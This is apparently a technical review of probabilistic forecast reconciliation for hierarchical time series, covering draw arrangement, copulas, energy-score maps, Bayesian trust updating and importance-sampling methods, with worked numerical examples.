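Forecasters often have good draws for each series but no joint model. They must then match the draws into rows before applying the map, and the matching determines the dependence between series. *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (Jeon, Panagiotelis and Petropoulos, 2018) tests three ways of matching on data from two wind farms in Crete. The hierarchy divides the next day's output into blocks of 24, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 hours, which makes 60 values. Each of the eight levels had its own model, so the simulated paths of different levels were unrelated.

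The permuted arrangement shuffles the draws of each of the 60 values at random, which makes the values independent. The stacked arrangement keeps each level's simulated paths intact and places them side by side, so there is dependence within a level but none between levels. The ranked arrangement sorts the draws of each value, so one row contains the lowest draw of every value and another contains the highest. This gives the strongest possible positive dependence. Each row contains the same quantile of every value, so reconciling the rows amounts to reconciling the quantiles.

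Jeon and colleagues fitted the models on six months of hourly data from 2006, tuned the reconciliation weights on the next three months and tested on the last three. The table gives the CRPS in megawatts, averaged over the levels and both farms. The unreconciled forecasts scored 1.74. The table shows ranges for the tuned weights, one weight for each level, because they came in three versions with different constraints.

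| Arrangement | Bottom-up | Weighted least squares | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.64–1.72 |
| Stacked | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.86–2.14 |
| Ranked | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.58–1.59 |

How the draws were arranged mattered more than which reconciliation map was used, probably because reconciliation averages several forecasts of the same quantity, and averaging independent draws makes the resulting distribution too narrow. If two forecasts of the same output both have a standard deviation of 2, the average of independent draws has a standard deviation of 1.41, while the average of ranked draws keeps a standard deviation of 2. Under the fixed maps, the stacked draws scored almost the same as the permuted ones, which suggests that the simulated paths contained little dependence between hours. Ranking helped mostly at the top of the hierarchy. With weighted least squares, it reduced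 the CRPS of the daily forecast from 1.69 to 1.32, but that of the hourly forecasts only from 1.74 to 1.73.

Panagiotelis and colleagues warn that ranking may have worked only because wind output is strongly dependent from one block of time to the next. It could be badly wrong for a shop whose products sell independently. If sales of 100 such products each have a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 10, but summing ranked draws gives 100. Zhang, Li and Kang (2023), in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization*, object more broadly that such methods rest on too many artificial assumptions.

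One way to take the arrangement from data is to use a copula, which describes how the ranks of several variables are related, separately from the distribution of each variable. *Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series* (Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman, 2017) introduced a method of this kind, and *Hierarchical Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity Demand With Smart Meter Data* (Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman, 2021) developed it further for household electricity demand.

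The method reorders the draws so that their ranks match those of past residuals. Suppose that on four past dates store A's residuals ranked 2, 4, 1 and 3 from lowest to highest, and store B's ranked 1, 4, 2 and 3. If the sorted draws are 7, 9, 11 and 13 for A and 16, 19, 21 and 24 for B, the reordered pairs are (9, 16), (13, 24), (7, 19) and (11, 21). Their totals are 25, 37, 26 and 32. Pairing the draws in sorted order would have given totals of 23, 28, 32 and 37, which are more spread out.

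For a large tree, the procedure works upwards. It reorders the draws of the series under one parent, adds them up to get draws for the parent, and then reorders the parent's draws along with those of its siblings. This requires modelling only the dependence within each small group of siblings, not the joint distribution of all the series. Ben Taieb and colleagues found this sufficient for the smart-meter hierarchy. The forecasts for the upper series affect the result only through their means, because the method shifts the draws to match the means from MinT.

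Panagiotelis and colleagues criticise this last step for ignoring whatever else the upper forecasts contain. For example, if the model for a city's total demand correctly predicts an unusually uncertain evening, the width of its forecast distribution has no effect on the result. They also point out that the number of draws must equal the number of past residuals, because each draw takes its rank from one past date. This is harmless with long smart-meter records, but would be restrictive with ten years of quarterly data.

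### Learning the map from a score

MinT chooses its map to minimise error variances, which concern only the accuracy of the means. Panagiotelis and colleagues propose choosing the map to give the best distribution. They use

ỹ = S(d + Gŷ)

where d is a vector of n_b constants, and they look for the d and G that minimise the average energy score on past data. They do not require GS = I. Under that condition, no map can spread out draws that are coherent but too close together. A free G can, and d can remove a constant bias.

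They also prove that if the base and true distributions are both elliptical, a family that includes the Gaussian and the multivariate t, some choice of d and G recovers the true distribution exactly, however wrong the base mean and covariance are. Calculating this choice directly would require knowing the true distribution, so it has to be learned.

For one past date with outcome y, the energy score of a candidate map can be estimated from N pairs of reconciled draws, ỹᵢ and ỹᵢ*:

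(1/N) Σ ‖y − ỹᵢ‖ − (1/2N) Σ ‖ỹᵢ − ỹᵢ*‖

The estimate changes slightly with each new set of draws, which rules out methods that need exact values. Stochastic gradient descent works despite this noise. It calculates how a small change in each entry of d and G would affect the estimated score, adjusts all the entries slightly to lower the score, and repeats with new draws. *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation via energy score optimisation* (Panagiotelis, 2020) describes functions for this in the R package ProbReco.

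G is difficult to learn for a large hierarchy because it has so many weights. It has n_b rows and n columns, so the seven-series hierarchy in Panagiotelis and colleagues' simulations needs 4 × 7 = 28 weights, plus 4 constants. M5 would need 30,490 × 42,840, or about 1.3 billion weights. The whole dataset has about 59 million bottom-level observations, which is one for every 22 weights or so. Most of the weights would have to be fixed at zero or tied together.

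Jeon and colleagues' tuned weights are an example of such a restriction, with only eight free numbers. Even so, with stacked draws, eight unconstrained weights gave a CRPS of 2.14, worse than the 1.97 from weighted least squares. Requiring the weights to sum to one lowered the CRPS to 1.86.

Panagiotelis and colleagues report that score optimisation brings the clearest gains when the base models are severely misspecified, and performs similarly to ordinary projection when the misspecification is milder. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Reconciliation in R* that they left score optimisation out of their package FoReco because, in their view, regression-based methods such as MinT typically outperform it and take less computation.

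### What the software does

FoReco takes draws that the user has already made and reconciles them one by one to produce a set of coherent draws. It does this with `cssmp()` for ordinary hierarchies, `tesmp()` for sums over time and `ctsmp()` for both together. Each can apply any of the package's linear reconciliation functions to the draws, and the default is least squares.

This step cannot restore dependence that the base draws lack, so the user has to supply joint draws. For sums over time, the function `teboot()` produces them by resampling residuals in blocks. Girolimetto and colleagues demonstrate it on Italian electricity demand, with models for eight frequencies from hourly to daily. In Python, Nixtla's `hierarchicalforecast.probabilistic_methods` module includes a reconciled bootstrap and a copula method called PERMBU. The bootstrap makes 100 draws by default, which is few for extreme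 quantiles because only two or three lie above the 97.5% quantile.

### Fractions and negative values

When the series are counts, projection can produce fractional or negative values, even if every base draw is a non-negative whole number. Suppose that a draw for two slow-selling products and their total is 0, 1 and 3. With the weights of the earlier example, projection removes the incoherence of 2 by changing the draw to 0.32, 1.72 and 2.04. These values add up, but they are not whole numbers, and the first product no longer has zero sales. A draw of 0, 3 and 1 becomes −0.32, 2.28 and 1.96, which gives the first product negative sales.

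The simplest way to remove negative values is to set those at the bottom level to zero and add up again, which gives 0, 2.28 and 2.28. Girolimetto and colleagues kept their tourism draws non-negative with a simple heuristic. Setting negative values to zero can only raise a total, so in a hierarchy with thousands of slow-selling products, many small increases may add up to a noticeable upward bias.

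A more careful repair minimises MinT's least squares criterion subject to every entry of b being at least zero. In the example, this gives 0, 2.14 and 2.14, because the second product's value falls to compensate for the first being held at zero. FoReco has several algorithms for non-negative reconciliation, including a quadratic programming solver. The theorem still applies because it does not need a linear map, but a single matrix multiplication no longer suffices and each draw may require its own optimisation.

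Whole numbers are harder to restore. The forecaster can round the reconciled bottom values and add them up again, and FoReco's bottom-up function has an option for this. The draw of 0.32, 1.72 and 2.04 then becomes 0, 2 and 2. But rounding errors may not cancel, so if a draw assigns 0.3 units to each of 100 products, their total falls from 30 to zero. Rounding only the total would make the draw incoherent again. Conditioning avoids these repairs for counts because it gives probability only to combinations of whole numbers that already add up.

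## How do Bayesian models learn how far to trust each base forecast?

Unlike projection, Bayesian models can account for uncertainty about the weights. Many start from a prior distribution for the series, built without the base forecasts, and then update it with each base forecast. How much each forecast changes the prior depends on an unknown quantity, such as the forecast's correlation with past outcomes. The model estimates this quantity from past data, and the final distribution averages over its plausible values.

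### West and Harrison's updating rule

The idea is older than most work on reconciliation. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* traces it to a 1989 book by West and Harrison, and Hollyman and colleagues restate the rule in their 2024 paper. Suppose that the prior gives a total a mean of m and a variance of v, and that an outside forecast gives the same total a mean of m̂ and a variance of v̂. The revised mean and variance are

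m* = m + ρ(m̂ − m)

v* = (1 − ρ²)v + ρ²v̂

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures trust in the outside forecast. At ρ = 0 the forecast has no effect, and at ρ = 1 it replaces the prior. The formulas follow from a simple regression. Suppose the outside forecaster's figure varies as much as the total and has correlation ρ with it. Knowing the figure exactly would leave a variance of (1 − ρ²)v, and uncertainty about the figure adds ρ²v̂.

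The next step passes the revised total down to the bottom series. Let Q be their prior covariance matrix and let q list each one's covariance with the total. The bottom means change by q(m* − m)/v, so a series that varies closely with the total takes a large share of the revision. The new covariance matrix is

Q − qq'(v − v*)/v²

(The 2024 paper prints the outside forecast's variance in the denominator, but its worked example matches only the prior variance, which this report uses.) This step assumes that the outside forecast contains no information about how the total divides among the stores. If the forecast is high because store A is planning a sale, the rule still spreads the increase over all the stores according to their covariances.

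The same formulas work when the outside forecast concerns a single bottom series. In Hollyman and colleagues' example, series A and B each have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. An outside forecast gives A a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9. With ρ = 1, A takes these values. B has no new forecast, but its mean moves to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 because it is correlated with A. The variance of B falls to 1 − 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.975, and the covariance to 0.45. With ρ = 0.5, the mean of A would move only to 0.05 and that of B to 0.025.

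A forecast of the total works the same way. The prior variance of A + B is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and each series has a covariance of 1.5 with the total. If an outside forecast of the total has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 2, and ρ is 1, the mean of each series rises by 0.3. Their variances fall to 0.75 and their covariance to 0.25, so the total has a variance of 0.75 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 2, which matches the outside forecast.

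This rule is more cautious than MinT. In the earlier example of two stores, the store forecasts implied a total of 30 with a variance of 13, and the direct forecast was 36 with a variance of 12. MinT gave 33.12 with a variance of 6.24. With the stores' sum as the prior and a ρ of 0.52, the trust rule gives the same mean but a variance of 12.73. MinT treats the two forecasts as independent evidence, so combining them reduces the variance. The trust rule takes a weighted average of the two variances, which can never be lower than the smaller one. This is a safeguard if both forecasts rest on the same information, but it wastes information if they are independent.

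### Estimating trust from past forecasts

*Hierarchies Everywhere* (Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, 2022) estimates ρ rather than leaving the forecaster to choose it. Its prior is a time series model for the bottom series. Each series has its own level and monthly pattern, but all follow the same equations and adapt at the same slow rate. Adding up the bottom series with S gives a prior for the whole hierarchy.

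For each series, the model standardises two sets of past differences, the outcome minus the prior mean and the base forecast minus the prior mean, and regresses the first on the second. The slope is ρ, and ρ² is the share of the prior's error variance that the base forecast explains. Trust is therefore relative to the prior, so an accurate base forecast can have a ρ near zero if the prior already contains the same information.

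Estimates of ρ for single series are noisy, so the model pulls them towards a common value, ρ₀, on the assumption that forecasts from the same algorithm tend to be about equally good. The prior for each ρ has a standard deviation of 0.1 around ρ₀. The prior for ρ₀ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the starting assumption is that the base forecasts add nothing. On Australian tourism data, ρ₀ stayed near 0.3, so a typical base forecast explained about a tenth of the variance left unexplained by the prior model. ρ₀ rose when tourism was trending, because the base forecasts could follow a trend, which the prior model did not include.

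Averaging over an unknown ρ widens the interval when the forecasts disagree strongly, which the Gaussian formula with a fixed W cannot do. Take a single series whose prior errors have a standard deviation of 10, and suppose that ρ has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the base forecast is above the prior mean by one standard deviation of the gap between them, the mean rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it is six standard deviations above, the mean rises by 18. With ρ known, the variance would be 91 in both cases. With ρ uncertain, it is 91 in the first case and 126 in the second, because uncertainty about ρ adds more variance when the base forecast is further from the prior mean.

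### Factors that follow the hierarchy

A base forecast for one series should also revise the forecasts of related series, so the model needs the covariances between them. *Hierarchies Everywhere* uses an example from West and Harrison to show why even weak dependence matters. Each of 1,000 products has a demand variance of 100, 1 from a factor that affects all the products and 99 specific to that product. Knowing the factor would reduce the variance of one product by 1%. It would reduce the variance of total demand from 1,099,000 to 99,000 (91%), because the factor's effects add up across products and the product-specific variations largely cancel.

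The model uses latent factors of this kind, inferred from the series. The tourism data have 12: one for the whole country, one for each of four purposes of travel and one for each of seven states. A bottom series, such as holiday trips to one region, depends only on the factors for the country, its purpose and its state. With 76 regions and four purposes there are 304 bottom series, so the model has 912 factor loadings (the strengths of these dependences), 304 specific variances and a small covariance matrix for the factors. An unrestricted covariance matrix would have 46,360 distinct entries to estimate from 96 months of data.

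In theory, one calculation could then update the bottom series with all the base forecasts at once. The paper rejects this for two reasons. It would require inverting a large matrix that has no ordinary inverse, and it would assume that the noise in different base forecasts is independent. That is implausible when one region dominates a total and similar models forecast both. The method therefore updates the bottom series separately with the forecasts from each of the eight levels, which gives eight coherent forecasts of the whole hierarchy. It then combines these with weights that sum to almost exactly one. (The paper prints a plus sign in its formula for the updated variance where the standard formula has a minus. Read literally, it would make every forecast add uncertainty.)

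### What the Gibbs sampler draws

If the factors, loadings, trust coefficients and level weights were known, the whole calculation would be Gaussian and would need no simulation. The difficulty is that they are all unknown and that the model multiplies them together. The covariance of the bottom series, for example, depends on factors multiplied by loadings. If either is known, finding the other is an ordinary regression, but there is no convenient formula for their joint distribution. Gibbs sampling exploits this by drawing each group of unknowns in turn, with the others held at their latest values. Each pass has five steps:

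1. Draw the levels and seasonal patterns of the bottom series, given the current covariance matrix.
2. Draw the factors with one regression per month across all the series, rescale them so that factors from different levels are uncorrelated, and draw the loadings with one regression per series across all the months.
3. Draw ρ for every series, along with the common value ρ₀.
4. For each level of the hierarchy, draw a revision of the bottom series based on that level's forecasts.
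5. Draw the weights that combine the levels, and the covariance matrix of the remaining errors.

The authors discarded the first 1,000 passes and kept every second pass of the next 2,000. The resulting 1,000 draws reflect uncertainty about the factors, the trust coefficients and the weights as well as ordinary noise. Steps 1 and 2 do not use the results of the later steps, so uncertainty carries mainly forward, and the base forecasts cannot correct a poor estimate of the factors. Each forecast month took about three minutes on a graphics processor. Their 2024 paper sets ρ to 1, moves the assessment of the forecasts to a final regression and gives up sampling in order to handle larger hierarchies.

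Blagov and Krause (2026) build reconciliation into a Bayesian vector autoregression, a model in which several economic series depend on each other's past values. They sample the unobserved high-frequency values and use them to estimate the covariance of the forecast errors. Reconciliation is then a special case of conditional forecasting, which standard algorithms can handle.

### Results on Australian tourism

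*Hierarchies Everywhere* tests the method on all 525 tourism series, from 131 starting dates. The table gives averages over horizons of 1 to 12 months. R² is the percentage by which a forecast reduces squared error compared with the series' seasonal average, so higher is better. The energy scores are percentages of the score of the unreconciled base forecasts, so lower is better. MinT uses a shrunk W, and "HE" stands for *Hierarchies Everywhere*.

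| Level | R², base | R², MinT | R², HE | Energy score, MinT | Energy score, HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.3 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 94.0 | 96.3 |
| Australia by purpose | 33.8 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 95.2 | 102.7 |
| States | 28.0 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 94.3 | 97.5 |
| States by purpose | 13.6 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Zones | 11.3 | 14.1 | 17.0 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Zones by purpose | 4.1 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
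| Regions | 5.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Regions by purpose | −0.1 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 92.1 | 91.6 |

The method's main success is its point forecasts, which beat MinT at seven of the eight levels, with the largest gains on the noisy regional series. Learned trust may not explain most of this improvement. The paper also tested a simpler combination method that avoids estimating a large covariance matrix, and it reached 11.2 for regions, nearly two thirds of the way from MinT to the full model. The paper did not test a version with ρ held fixed, so it is unknown how much learning ρ contributes.

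The evidence that the Bayesian method gives better distributions is weaker. MinT has the lower energy score at six levels, although the difference for zones is negligible, and the Bayesian method leads by about half a percent at the two regional levels. The paper reports that its method had the best energy score for the whole hierarchy. Both results can be correct, because the energy score of a set of series is not the sum of the scores of its parts. But a forecaster who needed a distribution for national or state tourism would have done better with MinT.

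The model also provides diagnostics that MinT does not. The weight on the forecast of the national total was slightly negative at first but exceeded 25% by the end of the period. The bottom-level base forecasts, which take the most time to produce, had low weights throughout. This suggests that a forecaster could omit them and rely on the prior at that level. The method allows this because it does not need exactly one forecast for every series.

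### Unknown bias in Swiss exports

A base forecast may also be consistently too high or too low. In *Forecasting Swiss Exports Using Bayesian Forecast Reconciliation*, Eckert, Hyndman and Panagiotelis (2019) study 13,118 series of goods exports, grouped by destination and product category. Their Bayesian framework estimates reconciliation biases explicitly. It also lets forecasters use prior judgment to give weight to particular forecasts and can rule out negative reconciled values, which would make no sense for exports. They report strong evidence that reconciliation improved accuracy.

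In the two-store example, suppose that the direct forecast of the total, 36, may be biased, and that the forecaster's prior for the bias has a mean of zero and a variance of 25. The forecast's error variance rises from 12 to 37. The reconciled total is then 31.56 instead of 33.12, and its variance is 9.62 instead of 6.24. For a single period, adding 25 to the total's entry in W would give the same answer. Over many periods the two approaches differ, because bias, unlike noise, persists. If the forecast of the total is about 6 too high month after month, a model with a bias term can learn to subtract 6 and then trust the corrected forecast. A larger entry in W would only reduce the forecast's weight.

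Forecasters can also apply judgment to whole levels of a hierarchy. *A Bayesian Model for Forecasting Hierarchically Structured Time Series* (2017) produces point forecasts that reflect a preference for accuracy at particular levels.

### Modelling only the bottom series

A forecaster who makes no separate forecasts for the upper series doesn't have to decide how far to trust each base forecast. In *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series*, Bertani, Jensen and Satopää (2025) fit one Bayesian model to all the bottom series and sum its draws to get the upper series, so every draw is coherent. They prove that the true joint distribution of the bottom series is enough to minimise any strictly proper score for the whole hierarchy, since the upper series are sums of the bottom ones.

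The proof concerns the true distribution, which is unknown in practice, so the result depends on how well the model approximates it. Bertani and colleagues assume Gaussian errors with an unrestricted covariance matrix that does not change over time. They model the mean of each series as a linear function of past values of all the series. With 304 tourism series and twelve monthly lags, that would give 3,648 possible predictors per series and about 1.1 million coefficients in total. To reduce this number, a fast filter picks a set number of predictors for each series, and the Bayesian model then shrinks the coefficients of those that do not help or drops them.

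They report better accuracy than competing methods on Australian tourism and on Walmart's sales of hobby products. The gains were generally larger at the upper levels, where dependence between the bottom series has the most effect. In an inventory exercise with the Walmart data, their order quantities also came closest to the intended service levels. However, this approach has no separate upper forecasts to correct the bottom model if it misses a weak trend that is visible only in the total.

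*Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* keeps models at every level but encourages coherence while estimating their parameters. Parent and child series share a prior, so a noisy series can use information from its relatives. A penalty treats the gap between the fitted upper values and the sum of the fitted lower ones as Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation that the user sets. If that standard deviation is 2 units, gaps of more than 6 should be rare. The method avoids estimating the covariance of errors several steps ahead, and it allows small gaps where forcing the forecasts to add up would make them unrealistic. But the penalty applies to the fitted means and does not make individual draws add up, so a user who needs exact coherence still has to reconcile the draws.

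## How can one sample from the base forecasts given that the series must add up?

Reconciliation by conditioning starts from the joint base distribution, keeps only the outcomes in which the series add up, and rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one. Let π̂(u, b) be the base probability that the upper series take the values u and the bottom series the values b. The reconciled probability of b is then

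π̃(b) = π̂(Ab, b) / Σ π̂(Ax, x)

where the sum runs over every possible set of bottom values x. The denominator is the base probability that the series add up. It is the same for every b, so the definition usually appears in the shorter form π̃(b) ∝ π̂(Ab, b), where ∝ means "proportional to". If the upper forecasts are independent of the bottom ones, π̂(Ab, b) is the product π̂_u(Ab) π̂_b(b). This multiplies the probability of b under the bottom forecasts by the probability of its sums under the upper forecasts.

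Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2022), in *Efficient probabilistic reconciliation of forecasts for real-valued and count time series*, apply the same formula to continuous forecasts, with densities in place of probabilities and an integral in place of the sum. They derive the formula by conditioning on the difference u − Ab being zero, because continuous draws add up exactly with probability zero. Conditioning instead on the ratio of a total to the sum of its parts being one would describe the same event but multiply the density by the size of the total.

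### A Poisson example

Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu (2022), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*, give an example with a year and its two halves. The base forecasts are independent Poisson distributions with means of 2 and 4 for the half-years and 9 for the year. The Poisson probability of x with mean λ is e^(−λ) λ^x / x!. The base probability of 2 in the first half, 5 in the second and 7 in the year is therefore 0.271 × 0.156 × 0.117 = 0.00495. The denominator adds up such products for every pair of half-year values:

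Σ Σ e^(−15) × 2^b₁ × 4^b₂ × 9^(b₁+b₂) / (b₁! b₂! (b₁+b₂)!)

Grouping the pairs by their total, s = b₁ + b₂, reduces this to a single sum:

e^(−15) × Σ 54^s / (s!)² = e^(−15) × (1 + 54 + 729 + 4,374 + 14,762 + …) = 0.0775

Three independent draws from the base forecasts would add up 7.75% of the time, and the reconciled probability of (2, 5) is 0.00495/0.0775 = 0.064.

Corani and colleagues call the reconciled distribution analytically intractable. The reconciled probability of a total s is not Poisson, because its denominator contains (s!)² instead of s!. The infinite sum that normalizes it has no elementary formula, though software can compute it as a value of a Bessel function. In a larger tree, each upper series introduces the factorial of another partial sum, and the sums no longer reduce to a single sum. Gaussian densities avoid the problem because their product has the same form as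 each factor.

In this small case, the first 20 terms are enough for an accurate answer:

| Series | Base mean | Reconciled mean | Base variance | Reconciled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2 | 2.36 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Second half | 4 | 4.73 | 4 | 3.21 |
| Year | 9 | 7.09 | 9 | 3.68 |

Corani and colleagues simulated the distribution and report means of 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2. The Gaussian formula gives the same means from the same base means and variances, so the shape of the distributions has little effect on the means here.

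As in the Gaussian example, reconciliation makes the two parts negatively correlated, here at −0.30. The correlation can also be positive, as in another example from Corani and colleagues. Suppose each half-year has either no sales or one, all four combinations have probability 0.25, and the forecast for the year gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to totals of 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each combination's probability by that of its total gives 0.125 for no sales, 0.05 for each combination with one sale, and 0.075 for two sales. Dividing by their sum, 0.3, gives reconciled probabilities of 0.417, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.25, and the correlation is +0.31. The annual forecast gives totals of 0 and 2 more probability than independent half-years would, so conditioning makes the two halves more likely to be alike.

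### How conditioning differs from projection

Projection moves every base draw to a coherent point, meaning one where the series add up. Conditioning uses the base distribution only at coherent points, which Carrara and colleagues describe as slicing the joint density. It preserves the relative probabilities of coherent outcomes, so if one is three times as likely as another before reconciliation, it remains so afterwards. Conditioning gives the same result as projection with MinT's weights when the forecasts are jointly Gaussian, but the two can be very different otherwise.

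Suppose that, in the two-store example, the forecast of the total includes a 10% chance of a festival that would raise total sales to about 80. The stores' models do not include the festival, and their forecasts still sum to about 30. Projection with the earlier weights keeps the festival in 10% of the reconciled draws, with a total of about 56. Conditioning almost eliminates it, because the stores' forecasts give such high sales almost no probability. This improves the forecast if the festival was a mistake, but seriously harms it if the model for the total used information that the stores' models lacked. Zambon and colleagues identify conditioning's neglect of incoherent outcomes as a major difference from projection and leave its consequences to future work.

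Disagreement between the forecasts can also widen the reconciled distribution, which never happens with the Gaussian formula. Zambon's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2022), gives an example with Poisson forecasts whose means are 0.5 and 0.8 for two bottom series and 6 for their total. Conditioning raises the variance of the first bottom series from 0.5 to 0.81 and that of the second from 0.8 to 1.13.

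Conditioning also keeps counts whole and non-negative. In *Discrete forecast reconciliation*, Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang (2023) propose an alternative closer to projection, which moves the probability of each incoherent outcome to the nearest coherent ones. For example, if two products sell 0 and 1 but their total is 0, changing either the second product or the total by one unit restores the sum. They choose how to divide the probability between these two corrections by minimising the squared error of past probability forecasts.

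Zhang and colleagues argue that a trained map can correct misspecified base forecasts, including missing dependence between series, whereas conditioning only restricts them to values that add up. The objection is reasonable, but their experiments do not include conditioning, so they do not show which approach forecasts better. The trained map is also large and slow to train. For a product sold in four stores, with at most four sales a day in each, it has 25,420 weights and took 26 minutes to train.

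### MCMC with uncertain evidence

Corani and colleagues treat the upper forecasts as uncertain evidence about the bottom series. Given a forecast for the year's total, for example, they multiply the probability of each pair of half-year values by the forecast probability of its sum. If they knew the total was exactly 7, they would instead eliminate every pair with a different sum. If the upper forecasts are independent, the forecaster can apply them in any order and omit any that are missing.

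To sample the result, they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard form of MCMC. In its simplest version, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Propose a random change to the current bottom values.
2. Calculate π̂_b(b) π̂_u(Ab) for the proposed values and divide it by the same product for the current values.
3. Accept the change if the ratio is at least one. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio, and keep the current values if it fails.

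The ratio does not involve the denominator of the reconciled distribution, which is hard to calculate. In the Poisson example, the ratio for a move from (2, 4) to (2, 5) is 36/35, so the algorithm always accepts this move. It accepts the reverse move with probability 35/36. In the long run, the chain visits each pair in proportion to its reconciled probability.

The program takes a few lines in PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian models. The user declares the half-years as Poisson variables, then declares the year as a third Poisson variable and enters the sum of the half-years as its observed value. PyMC then draws the samples.

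This method is slow because each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a chain cannot produce all its draws at once. Successive draws also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent draws. Corani and colleagues needed two to three minutes on a laptop for one monthly series with 12 bottom values and 16 sums over longer periods. They conclude that the approach does not suit hierarchies with many variables. It also requires a formula for each base forecast, but count models often provide only draws when forecasting more than one period ahead.

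### Plain importance sampling

Importance sampling needs no chain. The forecaster draws N sets of bottom values from the bottom forecasts, then gives each set a weight equal to the probability, or density, of its sums under the upper forecasts:

wᵢ = π̂_u(Abᵢ)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives a weighted sample from the reconciled distribution, because drawing from the bottom forecasts accounts for the factor π̂_b(b) and the weights account for the other factor, π̂_u(Ab).

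Suppose three draws in the Poisson example are (2, 4), (1, 3) and (3, 6), with totals of 6, 4 and 9. The forecast for the year gives these totals probabilities of 0.091, 0.034 and 0.132. Dividing each probability by their sum gives weights of 0.36, 0.13 and 0.51. Weighting the draws raises the mean total from 6.3 to 7.3. Three draws are far too few for a real estimate, but they show how the weights carry information from the forecast for the year to the half-years.

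When the weights are uneven, the draws with small weights contribute little. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches one when a single draw has nearly all the weight. The three draws above have an effective sample size of 2.5.

Importance sampling is fast because it handles all the draws together. Zambon and colleagues compared it with Metropolis–Hastings on a hierarchy with two Gaussian bottom series and their sum. A simple Metropolis–Hastings program in Python took about 4 seconds to make 10,000 draws, while importance sampling made and weighted 100,000 draws in about 0.014 seconds. Part of this gap is probably due to how slowly Python runs loops, but Metropolis–Hastings has to generate each chain in a loop.

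Importance sampling becomes inefficient when the base forecasts disagree strongly. If the upper forecasts are far above the sums of the bottom ones, few bottom draws have sums in the right region, and those few get most of the weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Zambon and colleagues prove that the divergence between the base and reconciled distributions of the bottom series equals the logarithm of the average weight minus the average logarithm of the weights. This quantity is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. The weights also become more uneven as the number of upper series grows, even if the disagreement is mild.

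### Bottom-Up Importance Sampling

Zambon and colleagues' remedy, Bottom-Up Importance Sampling, applies the upper forecasts one at a time. Take a tree with four bottom series, B1 to B4. U2 is the sum of B1 and B2, U3 is the sum of B3 and B4, and U1 is the sum of all four. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Draw N values for each bottom series from its base forecast.
2. Weight each pair (B1, B2) by the density of its sum under the forecast for U2.
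3. Resample N pairs from these, with replacement, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Do the same for the pairs (B3, B4), using the forecast for U3.
5. Put the first resampled pair from the left branch next to the first from the right branch, the second next to the second, and so on, to make N rows of four values.
6. Weight each row by the density of its sum under the forecast for U1, and resample N whole rows.

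The remaining rows are approximate draws from the reconciled distribution, and adding up the values within each row gives the upper series. If the hierarchy has more levels, the algorithm repeats these steps moving upwards.

Resampling by branch keeps useful draws that plain importance sampling would waste. Suppose one left pair in ten fits the forecast for U2, and one right pair in ten fits the forecast for U3. Only one complete draw in a hundred then fits both, so plain importance sampling gets about N/100 useful draws out of N. The new algorithm can join a good left pair from one draw to a good right pair from another, so each branch has about N/10 useful pairs. The drawback is that resampling copies some pairs several times and drops others.

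The proof that the algorithm is valid follows the same steps. If all the base forecasts are independent, the reconciled density is proportional to a product with one factor for each series:

π̂(b₁) π̂(b₂) π̂(b₃) π̂(b₄) × π̂_U2(b₁+b₂) × π̂_U3(b₃+b₄) × π̂_U1(b₁+b₂+b₃+b₄)

The initial draws have the density given by the first four factors. Weighting a sample by a function and resampling it multiplies its density by that function, with an error that vanishes as N grows. Each round therefore adds one of the remaining factors. Step 5 can combine any left pair (B1, B2) with any right pair (B3, B4) because the two branches are still independent. After step 6 all four series are dependent, so the algorithm keeps each row together.

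#### When the forecasts are draws

Each weight involves only one upper series, so the algorithm can use draws from that series' forecast instead of a formula. For a count, the forecaster can use the share of draws with each value. If 132 of 1,000 draws for the total equal 9, any set of bottom draws that sums to 9 gets a weight of 0.132. For a continuous series, Zambon and colleagues estimate the density with a kernel method, which replaces each draw with a narrow bump and adds up the bumps. This method would be impractical for the joint density of many upper series.

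Working directly with draws also avoids fitting a distribution to them. In Zambon and colleagues' experiments, fitting negative binomial distributions (a common family for counts) took about 1.2 seconds for a monthly hierarchy and 3.9 seconds for a weekly one. But shares of draws are unreliable estimates of probability in the tails. A sum that is unlikely but possible gets zero weight if it never occurs among the draws for the upper series. This matters most when the forecasts disagree and the plausible sums lie in the tail of the upper forecast.

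#### Grouped series

The argument about separate branches holds only for a tree, and not every hierarchy is one. For example, a year of 52 weekly values has 26 two-week sums, 13 four-week sums, 4 quarterly sums, 2 half-yearly sums and 1 annual sum, or 46 upper series in all. The two-week, four-week and annual sums form a tree, because each block fits inside a larger one. But the first quarter, which has 13 weeks, contains three four-week blocks and one week of a fourth, so the hierarchy is not a tree once the quarterly sums are included.

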